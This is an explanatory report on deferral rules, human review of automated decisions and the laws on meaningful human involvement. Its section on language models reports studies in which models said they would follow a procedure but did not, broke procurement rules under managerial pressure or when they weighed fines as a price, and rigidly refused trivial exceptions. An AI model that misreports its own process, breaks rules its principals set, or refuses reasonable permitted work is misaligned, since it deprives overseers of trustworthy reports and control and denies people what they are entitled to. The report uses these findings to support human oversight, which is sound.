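Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where case workers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The case workers had no written rule, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict the usual placement and counted departures from it as overrides. After a week in which about four more households than usual left transitional housing, the odds that case workers would move a household down to a shelter were 19% lower. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal budget year begins.

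This shows that case workers used their discretion differently when places were free, but not that a budget improves decisions, since nobody in St. Louis had one. Some of the "overrides" may be mistakes by the decision tree, and the Monday peak could come from households whose situation worsened over the weekend.

A budget also creates its own unfairness. Unused overrides expire at the end of the month, so a claimant with a modest argument for an exception might get one on the 30th but not on the 3rd. If the case worker has already used up the budget, even a claimant with a strong argument can't get one. The model also depends on case workers knowing how much good each override would do. If they can't tell strong cases from weak ones, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues apparently couldn't, a budget reduces good and bad overrides alike. A manager could instead use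 the limit as a prompt to discuss a case worker's overrides, without blocking further ones.

### Advice for people who will only partly follow it

All these methods try to raise adherence. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) instead take adherence as given and ask what a system should recommend to people who will follow its advice only some of the time.

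Their main example, restated here as a medical story, has two linked steps. Doctors now use an old drug that gives patients 50 points of health. A new drug gives 55 points if the doctor adjusts the dose after a week, but does 45 points of harm otherwise. Doctors are not used to the new drug and adjust the dose only if they follow the system's advice.

The best decision is to use the new drug and adjust the dose. But suppose doctors follow each piece of advice half the time. Half of the patients stay on the old drug, a quarter get the new drug with the adjustment, and a quarter get it without. The average is

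0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.25 × (−45) = 27.5 points,

which is far below the 50 points under current practice. Recommending the new drug does better than the old one only if doctors follow each step more than 95% of the time. At lower adherence, the best advice is to stay with the old drug.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring partial adherence can cause an arbitrarily large loss. They also show how to calculate the best advice for a known level of adherence. In a variation of the example, the doctors' habit at the second step is better than the advice, and following the system part of the time can be better than following it always or never.

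Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time. This reduced profitability by 5.8%, although the overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing. At the online retailer Alibaba, warehouse workers often rejected the recommended box size. Researchers changed the recommendation for orders where workers were likely to reject it, which reduced rejections by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

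A deferral rule has the same weakness if one step protects against the risk of another, such as "accept the system's income figure, then check for a second job". If staff tend to do only the first step, the office should have software block the award until someone has completed the check, or drop the instruction to accept the figure. A drawback of this approach is that it treats adherence as fixed, so an office that always adapts its advice to old habits may never find out whether training would have changed them.

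### When a language model applies the rule

An office may also write its deferral rule into a language model's instructions and let the model decide when to pass a case to a person. Models differ widely in how readily they do this by default. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction was in similar cases. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini would hand over half its cases at a stated accuracy of 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. One Llama model would have handed over most cases even at 100%.

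DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover. Under Chow's rule, a model should hand over any case where its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between deciding and handing over.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no mention of costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
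| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to nearly 100%, even on a type of decision that wasn't in the training. When Qwen wasn't told the accuracy, its score fell to about 84% because it made up a figure. But an office that already has the accuracy and the costs doesn't need a language model to compare them, since one line of code can send every case below 75% to a person.

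de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested that kind of arrangement at the Santander bank's AI lab. They gave an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, 300 invented banking cases and a written policy on when to approve, decline, escalate or defer. In a second version they added software checks outside the model. One check, for example, deferred any case with less than 15% of its information complete.

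The researchers measured how many deferrals were empty, meaning that a reviewer would learn almost nothing from them. A checklist gave each deferral one score for specific details, such as a named risk flag, and another for explaining why those details prevented a decision. A deferral that scored below 0.3 out of 1 on either measure counted as empty. One deferral began, "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation." It scored 0.25 for detail. It earned points for mentioning risk and for being more than 30 words long, but it named no fact about the case.

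With the written policy alone, 27% of deferrals were empty, compared with 7.4% with the software checks. The drop came from the software's deferrals, which used a template that named the missing information and which the researchers automatically gave full marks. The model itself did not improve, and about 41% of the deferrals it still wrote were empty. The difference between 27% and 7.4% was also not statistically significant, because the model deferred so few cases under the written policy.

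Overall accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, but the software checks had an advantage because the researchers had set the right answers using the same risk scores and flags. When they removed information from the files, the deferrals stayed informative but accuracy fell to 39%, so a well-explained deferral can still be the wrong decision.

Models may also say they will follow a procedure and then not follow it. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested six models that were told to check 50 files one at a time but could also use a tool that read them all at once. In the default condition, the models followed the procedure in none of the 60 sessions, although they usually said they would. Compliance varied by task. When told to, models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%.

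The failure to read files one by one was easy to correct. Removing the shortcut tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%, and a single corrective message fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time when told "do NOT batch read", though GPT-4o never did. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

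People could not detect the problem by reading the models' answers. When nine people saw only the text, their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. An office that tells a model to read the medical evidence before deferring should therefore check the log of files the model opened rather than rely on the model's own account.

Other violations are easy to detect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy supplies under a rule requiring environmentally certified vendors, who charged nearly twice as much. When the rule was a plain command, ten of the twelve always complied. When the researchers added that inspections were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, apparently because it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Pressure from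 managers also led models to break the rule. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. In 96% of violations, the model mentioned the rule it was breaking, so searching the models' stated reasons for mentions of the rule would catch most violations.

### Models that follow a rule too closely

Models can also follow a policy where most people would make an exception. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compared models from four companies with 303 people. In one case, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and sets a limit of $10, but the flour costs $10.01. In another, a family's income is one dollar above the limit for welfare benefits. Among the people, 92.3% would buy the flour and 79.1% would approve the benefits. The models nearly always refused both.

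People also considered the size of the breach. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles outside it. Most models refused almost regardless of distance. Asking the models to reason about ethics barely helped, but training them on people's explanations of their decisions made them more flexible, including in new situations.

The people's answers aren't necessarily right. An official may have no power to pay a family even a dollar over the limit, and a model that made such exceptions could do so thousands of times before anyone noticed. The experiment offered only yes or no, but a deferral rule can add the option of passing the case to someone with authority to make an exception. An office could set a margin around each limit, such as $20 of income, and have software send every refusal within it to a person.

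Models break a purchasing rule to save money but won't overspend by a cent on flour. This may be because the purchasing agents were also told to keep costs down, which conflicted with the rule, while the flour buyer had only the limit. An office should test its model both on cases where other instructions conflict with the rule and on cases that barely breach it.

### Tightening the rule or changing it

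Frequent departures from a rule don't by themselves show whether the staff or the rule is at fault. *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation of Medication Decision Support Systems* cites two studies of overridden medication alerts, in which 53% and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Stricter enforcement in those hospitals would have blocked more appropriate overrides than inappropriate ones.

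The pattern of departures from a rule helps to show whether the fault lies with the rule or with the people who don't follow it. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) broke down six months of overrides at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, by alert, site, job and department. Eleven of about 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time. One was a reminder for doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but it appeared if they opened the record before the pharmacists had finished their part. Staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pressing doctors to comply would not have helped, because the alert came too early.

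Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, had worked without such trouble until overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. Its programming had not changed, but the hospitals had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, so the alert no longer matched how people worked. When many staff suddenly start overriding a rule more often, that is a reason to ask what has changed around it before blaming anyone.

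Tightening enforcement makes sense when departures from the rule lead to worse decisions and staff had the time and information to follow it. If the 50 missed reviews in the benefits office were spread across ordinary claims, the obvious fix would be to have software route the files to reviewers. If staff missed them only in the busiest weeks, the office needs more reviewers or a lower cut-off, because forcing the files into the queue would only produce hurried reviews.

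The 90 extra reviews might instead suggest that the rule should send more claims to a person. Suppose 40 of them were claims from seasonal workers, chosen by many different case workers, and later tax records showed that the system had been wrong in 12. The system's error rate on those claims would be 30%, well above the reviewers' 12%, so the rule should probably send seasonal workers' claims to a person. But the case workers may have picked the most doubtful claims. Before changing the rule, the office should have people review a random sample of seasonal workers' claims and compare the reviewers' error rate with the system's.

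A rule may be worth keeping even when departing from it produces good results. If a rule exists to give claimants a hearing, the office should enforce it even if the audit finds that skipping hearings causes no extra errors.

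## What the law requires of human involvement

An office's record of who reviewed which claim also matters legally, because data protection and AI laws impose extra duties when no person really took part in a decision. The laws differ on what counts as taking part and who has to prove it.

To compare them, suppose a benefits office uses software that awards a claim if the claimant's chance of qualifying is above 96% and refuses it if the chance is below 1%. Every other claim goes to a case worker, who sees the score before deciding. Out of 1,000 claims, the software settles 800 and case workers settle 200. Most of the legal difficulty is in those 200, because no case worker takes part in the other 800, which makes them easy to classify.

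### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

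A benefits office will normally need a law that authorises its 800 automated decisions, including those that award benefits. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 give both entitlement to a benefit and denial of it as examples of legal effects.

The office can't avoid the ban by adding a token reviewer. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

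In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal is separate from the bill that postponed parts of the EU's AI Act, and an office should check whether the proposal has passed. The change would mainly help companies, which could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, but a benefits office would still need a law authorising it to automate decisions.

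### When the score is the decision

A lender in Germany refused someone a loan after getting a poor credit score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried that people would lack protection if scoring didn't count as a decision, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to.

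Under the ruling, a case worker's signature may not be enough to take the benefits office's 200 claims outside Article 22. If refusals nearly always follow low scores, a court could treat the score as the decision. This is an inference, because the SCHUFA case involved one organisation that produced the score and another that used it. The benefits office does both, so a claimant already knows whom to ask for an explanation.

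The court did not say how often a decision-maker must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it, and agreement figures alone can't settle the question. Frequent agreement doesn't prove carelessness, because careful reviewers also agree with a system that is usually right. The same is true of the approval rates for coding agents.

### The Uber cases

Dutch courts and the Dutch data protection authority have both had to decide whether people were involved in Uber's decisions to block drivers from its app. In the court case, drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said specialist staff had made the decisions, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for several drivers because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

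The authority found no human involvement to assess, so its case was simpler. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL had passed on a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. It suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low.

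Uber was fined both for making the automated decisions and for failing to tell drivers about them (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). Uber is appealing and says that people now take part in the decisions.

The benefits office's automatic refusals resemble the decisions in the authority's case, though a benefits law could authorise the refusals. The 200 reviewed claims are closer to the decisions in the court case, where the company had reviewers but couldn't prove they did much.

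Hennis argues, correctly, that the duty to involve a person stays with the organisation that decides about someone, even if it bought the software from a supplier. The SCHUFA ruling shows that a supplier of scores can also be making an automated decision, so the supplier may have this duty as well as the organisation that buys the scores.

The EDPS suggests that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should, as a precaution, presume that the system is making the decisions and provide oversight to match. It offers this as practical guidance, not as a legal interpretation.

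### The AI Act

Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision, while the EU's AI Act concerns whether people can oversee the system as a whole. The Act's high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The duties for such systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

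Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

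The AI Act does not require a person to decide each claim. Under the Act, software could settle the 800 clear claims while trained staff monitored the results and had the power to stop it. The office would still need a law authorising these automated decisions to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. Having a case worker carefully decide each of the other 200 claims would not satisfy the AI Act if nobody was monitoring the system for faults.

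A formal power to stop or override the system also provides little assurance if staff don't understand it, managers discourage it, or there is no time to use it, as Crick (2026) notes in *Human rights in the loop*. Crick is a chief scientific adviser in the UK government but was writing in a personal capacity.

### The UK's new test

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular situations.

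The UK no longer bans most solely automated decisions. Under Article 22C, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive information such as health data. Without explicit consent, an organisation can use such data in a solely automated decision only if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

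Another law, the Social Security Act 1998, already allows a computer to make many benefit decisions that would otherwise fall to the minister's officials, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. A British office could therefore keep its 800 automated decisions if it added the safeguards, though it would have to check the stricter rule for disability claims.

For the 200 doubtful claims, whether the safeguards apply depends on human involvement. The score is a form of profiling, so the more a case worker relies on it, the harder it is for the office to argue that a person was meaningfully involved. An office that isn't sure can offer everyone the safeguards, which avoids the dispute but means more reviews.

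In AI guidance written under the old Article 22, the UK data protection regulator expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation against other information and to have the authority to reject it. The regulator warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system, and the organisation can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in September 2026, saying that the presence of a person "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted by Crick). It recommended that the reviewer be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The committee's recommendations to the government are not law. If a court or minister adopted them, an office that shows case workers the score before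 they have read the file would find it harder to prove that their reviews are independent.

### The duty to inquire

British officials also have to follow general principles of public law that long predate AI. In 1976 the newly elected leaders of Tameside council dropped a plan to abolish selective schools, and the education secretary ordered the council to carry it out. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a court must check whether the decision-maker asked the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Courts have since left officials a lot of room to judge how much inquiry is enough.

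Under the benefits office's rule, a score of 60% leaves it unclear whether the claimant qualifies. A case worker who refused the claim because of the score, without asking for a missing payslip that would settle it, might well breach the Tameside duty. The office might also breach it by setting its 96% and 1% thresholds without checking the system's error rates. Both points are inferences from applying an established principle to new facts.

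In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. It found that the police had breached their equality duty by never trying to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The police argued that officers checked every match before acting on it, but the court held that this was not enough, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. A benefits office subject to the same duty can't rely on its case workers instead of testing the score for bias.

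### How strictly a rule may bind officials

If Parliament gives an official discretion, the official may not give it up by following a policy rigidly. Lawyers call doing so fettering discretion. The leading case is British Oxygen (1970). The Board of Trade could give grants for industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that a large department could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

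A deferral rule can therefore be strict if it allows exceptions. In a scheme of discretionary hardship payments, telling case workers to refuse every claim below a certain score would probably be unlawful. Telling them to refuse unless the claimant raises something the system didn't consider would be much safer legally. Using software to refuse such claims would probably also be unlawful if claimants had no way to put a new point to a person who could act on it. If the law fixes entitlement by exact criteria, as with many benefits, officials have little discretion to fetter, so the rule can bind them more tightly.

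Staff are not free to ignore the rule either. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court heard the case of Mandalia, a student who had applied for a visa with bank statements covering 22 days instead of the required 28. Under an internal instruction, immigration staff should have asked for the missing evidence, but they refused the application without asking. The court held the refusal unlawful because officials must follow their own policy unless they have a good reason not to.

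Mandalia did not know about the instruction when applying. It is a small step to infer that a British claimant could use the same principle to challenge a refusal if their file should have gone to a case worker but didn't, even if the office had never published its deferral rule.

In Bridges, the court also found that South Wales Police's policy had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. This finding concerned the right to privacy, so it won't apply to every deferral rule, but an instruction to use a system "where appropriate" is risky if the system intrudes on people's private lives.

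Together, these cases support an instruction much like Kentucky's bail law, which set a default and let judges depart from it if they gave reasons. But a British court would probably expect a fuller reason than "flight risk".

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to a wider range of decisions than Article 22. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Its duties apply if a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", so a public agency would have to check whether it counts as one.

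The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters (Staney, 2026), the rules presume that an AI score influenced a decision if someone at the organisation reviewed the score before or during the decision. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of having reviewed the samples and interviewed the candidates. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut the presumption.

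The organisation can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also show that the decision went against the system's output.

The score would be presumed to have influenced the decision on each of the benefits office's 200 reviewed claims unless the office had evidence otherwise. It would have no such evidence for the software's refusals, because nobody reviewed them. For the automatic awards, the office would only have to give general notice that it uses the system, because the heavier duties apply to adverse outcomes.

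Hiding the score from case workers might prevent the presumption from applying to the 200 claims, because the law excludes routine "administrative routing" that does not materially influence eligibility. But a case worker who knows the rule can infer from receiving a claim that its score was between 1% and 96%, and the office would have to argue that this knowledge does not materially influence eligibility.

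Treating overrides as evidence of independence could make decisions worse. A case worker who overrides a score already has some proof of independent review, while one who agrees with a correct score has to document the review. An office might encourage overrides to build up this evidence, but most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made overrides that were no better than random.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible versions of the test. In one, it suggested that a judgement the decision-maker recorded before the output was available could also serve as evidence. This is easy to log and audit. But in the heart-sound experiment, people who recorded their own answer first were no more accurate, so it is better evidence of independence than of good decisions.

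After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain what role the system played. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute defines the reviewer's job more fully than European law does. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
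- have training in how to conduct the review;
- know the system's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output;
- "not default to the system output".

According to Staney, the adopted rules give the organisation 45 days to finish this review and forbid it to use AI to assist.

The last item on the statute's list conflicts with a common type of deferral rule. If an office tells case workers to accept the score unless they have a reason not to, case workers who follow that instruction are defaulting to the system's output. The office could keep the instruction for first decisions but would need a different one for reviews on request. No court has yet interpreted the definition, which takes effect in January.

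Enforcement may start late because a court order has suspended it until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation. In early December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final.

### California and the federal government

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only systems that replace human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision on that basis.

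These rules apply to larger businesses and to those that handle a lot of personal data, and they don't cover public benefits. If a large lender used the same deferral rule for loans, the rules would cover the 800 automated decisions. The lender would have to let applicants opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with some exceptions. The rules wouldn't cover the 200 reviewed loans if the loan officers met all three conditions. Colorado's law would cover the same officers' decisions by default because the officers saw the score.

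Colorado's older privacy rules address weak reviewers more directly. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish solely automated, "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. Processing is "human reviewed" when a person looks at the output without seriously considering the data. Most other laws have only two categories, so that person must count as either involved or absent.

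An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget sets extra requirements for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Adding a reviewer doesn't by itself remove a system from this category, since the output can still be a principal basis for the reviewer's decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to seek human review and appeal.

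American courts have addressed related questions under the constitutional right to due process. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency cuts off someone's welfare payments. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but not as the determining factor. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. That requirement is close to the one Colorado now applies to employers and lenders.

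### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers the duties | What the reviewer must know and be able to do | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A decision with significant effects and no real human influence | Consider all relevant data; have authority and competence to change the result | The organisation that decides |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for benefits | Use of a high-risk system, with or without a reviewer | Know the system's limits and the risk of automation bias; be able to disregard or stop it | The provider for the design, the user for its staff |
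| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Not defined in the articles; the regulator's guidance expects active review and authority to disagree | The organisation that decides |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | An output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | To rebut the presumption: other substantial information, time, authority and expertise | The organisation, if it saw the output |
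| California, from January 2027 | A significant decision without human involvement | Interpret the output; analyse it with other information; have authority to change the decision | In practice, the business |
| US federal guidance | AI output as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Have suitable training; be able to intervene | The agency, which must document its compliance |

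### When inconsistent review defeats the claim

Suppose the office tells a court that a person decides every doubtful claim, but according to its log, case workers reviewed only 150 of the 200, and the system's answer became the decision without review in the other 50. Reviewing 75% of the claims is no defence for those 50, because Article 22 and its British replacement apply to each decision separately. If no law allows the office to automate doubtful claims, the 50 decisions are unlawful in the EU even if all of them were correct.

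The legal position depends on what went wrong, and some points are better established than others.

| What the log shows | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the file and the system's refusal stood | The decision was solely automated | Wording of the law; the Dutch authority's Uber decision, under appeal |
| Someone opened the file, but the office can't show that they did more than approve the score | A court may treat the decision as solely automated | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 |
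| Staff nearly always follow the score | The score itself may be the decision | Court of Justice in SCHUFA for a score sent to a lender; inference within one office |
| Staff skipped a review that the office's own policy required | A British court may quash the refusal | UK Supreme Court in Mandalia for visa evidence; inference for deferral rules |
| Reviews are thorough in one branch but not in another | The weaker branch's decisions are open to challenge | Inference |

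The last situation is the hardest for an office to handle. Suppose case workers in its North branch spend half an hour on each file, while those in South approve the score in a minute. Evidence of good training and careful review across the office won't help it defend a case brought by a South claimant. That evidence could even hurt, because North's records show what a real review looks like.

Staffing figures can also undermine the defence. If a proper review takes 40 minutes, 200 claims need about 133 hours. An office that gave its case workers only 60 hours allowed 18 minutes a claim. In Colorado, the office would struggle to show that the workers had enough time, whatever they wrote in the files.

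Skipped reviews can also make the office's letters untrue. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft published in August, would require a notice of an adverse outcome to be accurate and to describe the role of any human reviewer. If the office told everyone in the doubtful group by letter that a case worker had reviewed their claim, the letter would be false for the 50 whose files nobody opened. The software that produces the letters should include that statement only when the log records a review, rather than whenever the rule requires one.

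It is less clear how regulators will treat occasional lapses. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a promise isn't binding. The Chamber wanted the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. An office that found 50 missed reviews in its own audit and did nothing about them would still meet that definition.

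The best evidence that reviewers are really involved is probably a record of what they do when the system is wrong. If an office plants errors among the doubtful claims and its case workers catch most of them, it can show that they don't simply copy the score. None of the court rulings above relied on evidence of this kind, so it is uncertain how much weight a court would give it. The evidence also describes reviewers only as a group. If a claimant asks what happened to a particular file, the office needs the log entry for that file, including which documents the case worker opened.

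## Who is responsible when the rule fails or is ignored

A log can establish that nobody opened a claimant's file, but it doesn't settle who should answer for that. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses a disabled claimant. Under its deferral rule, a case worker must review every doubtful claim before the office refuses it. The mistake could have happened in four ways:

- The case worker followed the rule, but the rule was bad. It told staff to accept the system's mobility score, which nobody had tested on people whose condition varies from day to day.
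- The rule was good, and staff had the time and training to follow it, but this case worker refused the claim without opening the medical report.
- Most case workers skipped the medical reports. Managers saw this in the monthly figures and did nothing.
- A proper review takes 40 minutes, and the office allowed 18.

In every case the office owes the claimant an explanation and a correct decision, and the claimant shouldn't have to work out which of the four things happened.

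Inside the office, responsibility depends on why the rule failed or was ignored. Those who wrote and approved a bad rule should answer for it, though a case worker who could see that the score was wrong and had a way to object shares some of the responsibility. A case worker who ignored a workable rule should answer for that. If everyone ignored it, managers should answer first, because they had the figures and the power to act. If there was no time to follow it, whoever set the caseload should answer.

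In practice, the blame often falls on the case worker in all four cases.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably.

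Green argues that requiring a reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about the risk score but upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without it. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences. The court relied on judges' discretion and so avoided deciding whether the score was good enough to use.

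Oversight policies also shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed them too, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

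This argument fits the untested mobility score and the 18-minute reviews well. It is less convincing when a case worker with enough time and training ignores a good rule.

Green's view of the evidence is also too pessimistic for some tasks. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, having people judge only the statements GPT-4o was unsure about produced more accurate results than using GPT-4o alone. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians who had trained in AI literacy. An agency therefore needs evidence about its own task and reviewers.

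Green would require agencies to produce that evidence before they adopt a system. An agency would first rule out uses that violate people's rights no matter how accurate the system is. Green includes facial recognition by police among these. The agency would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how much the algorithm should be trusted, given the stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
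|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly or only people; use the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; use the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If the agency planned to have people work with the algorithm, it would test the two together, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

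If such a system later failed, people could ask why the agency adopted it, as well as whether the reviewer was paying attention. The agency would have a record of who judged the mobility score acceptable and on what evidence. A test would also have exposed the problem with 18-minute reviews, if the agency had used the real time limit.

The proposal helps less if staff gradually stop following the rule after launch, although Green also asks for continued monitoring. It could also give agencies a new excuse, since they could point to the council's approval as they now point to the reviewer. One solution would be to let approval lapse when monitoring shows that staff no longer work as they did in the tests.

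### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the nearest operator protects the system's reputation.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct reading of the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and chose to keep the reactor running. The operators made the accident worse, but the plant's managers resemble the benefits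 office managers who saw the monthly figures and did nothing.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had been at work for months before the press reported it. Elish suggests that both facts helped protect the technicians from blame. A benefits office could likewise wait to judge a case worker until someone has examined the rule, the log and the caseload.

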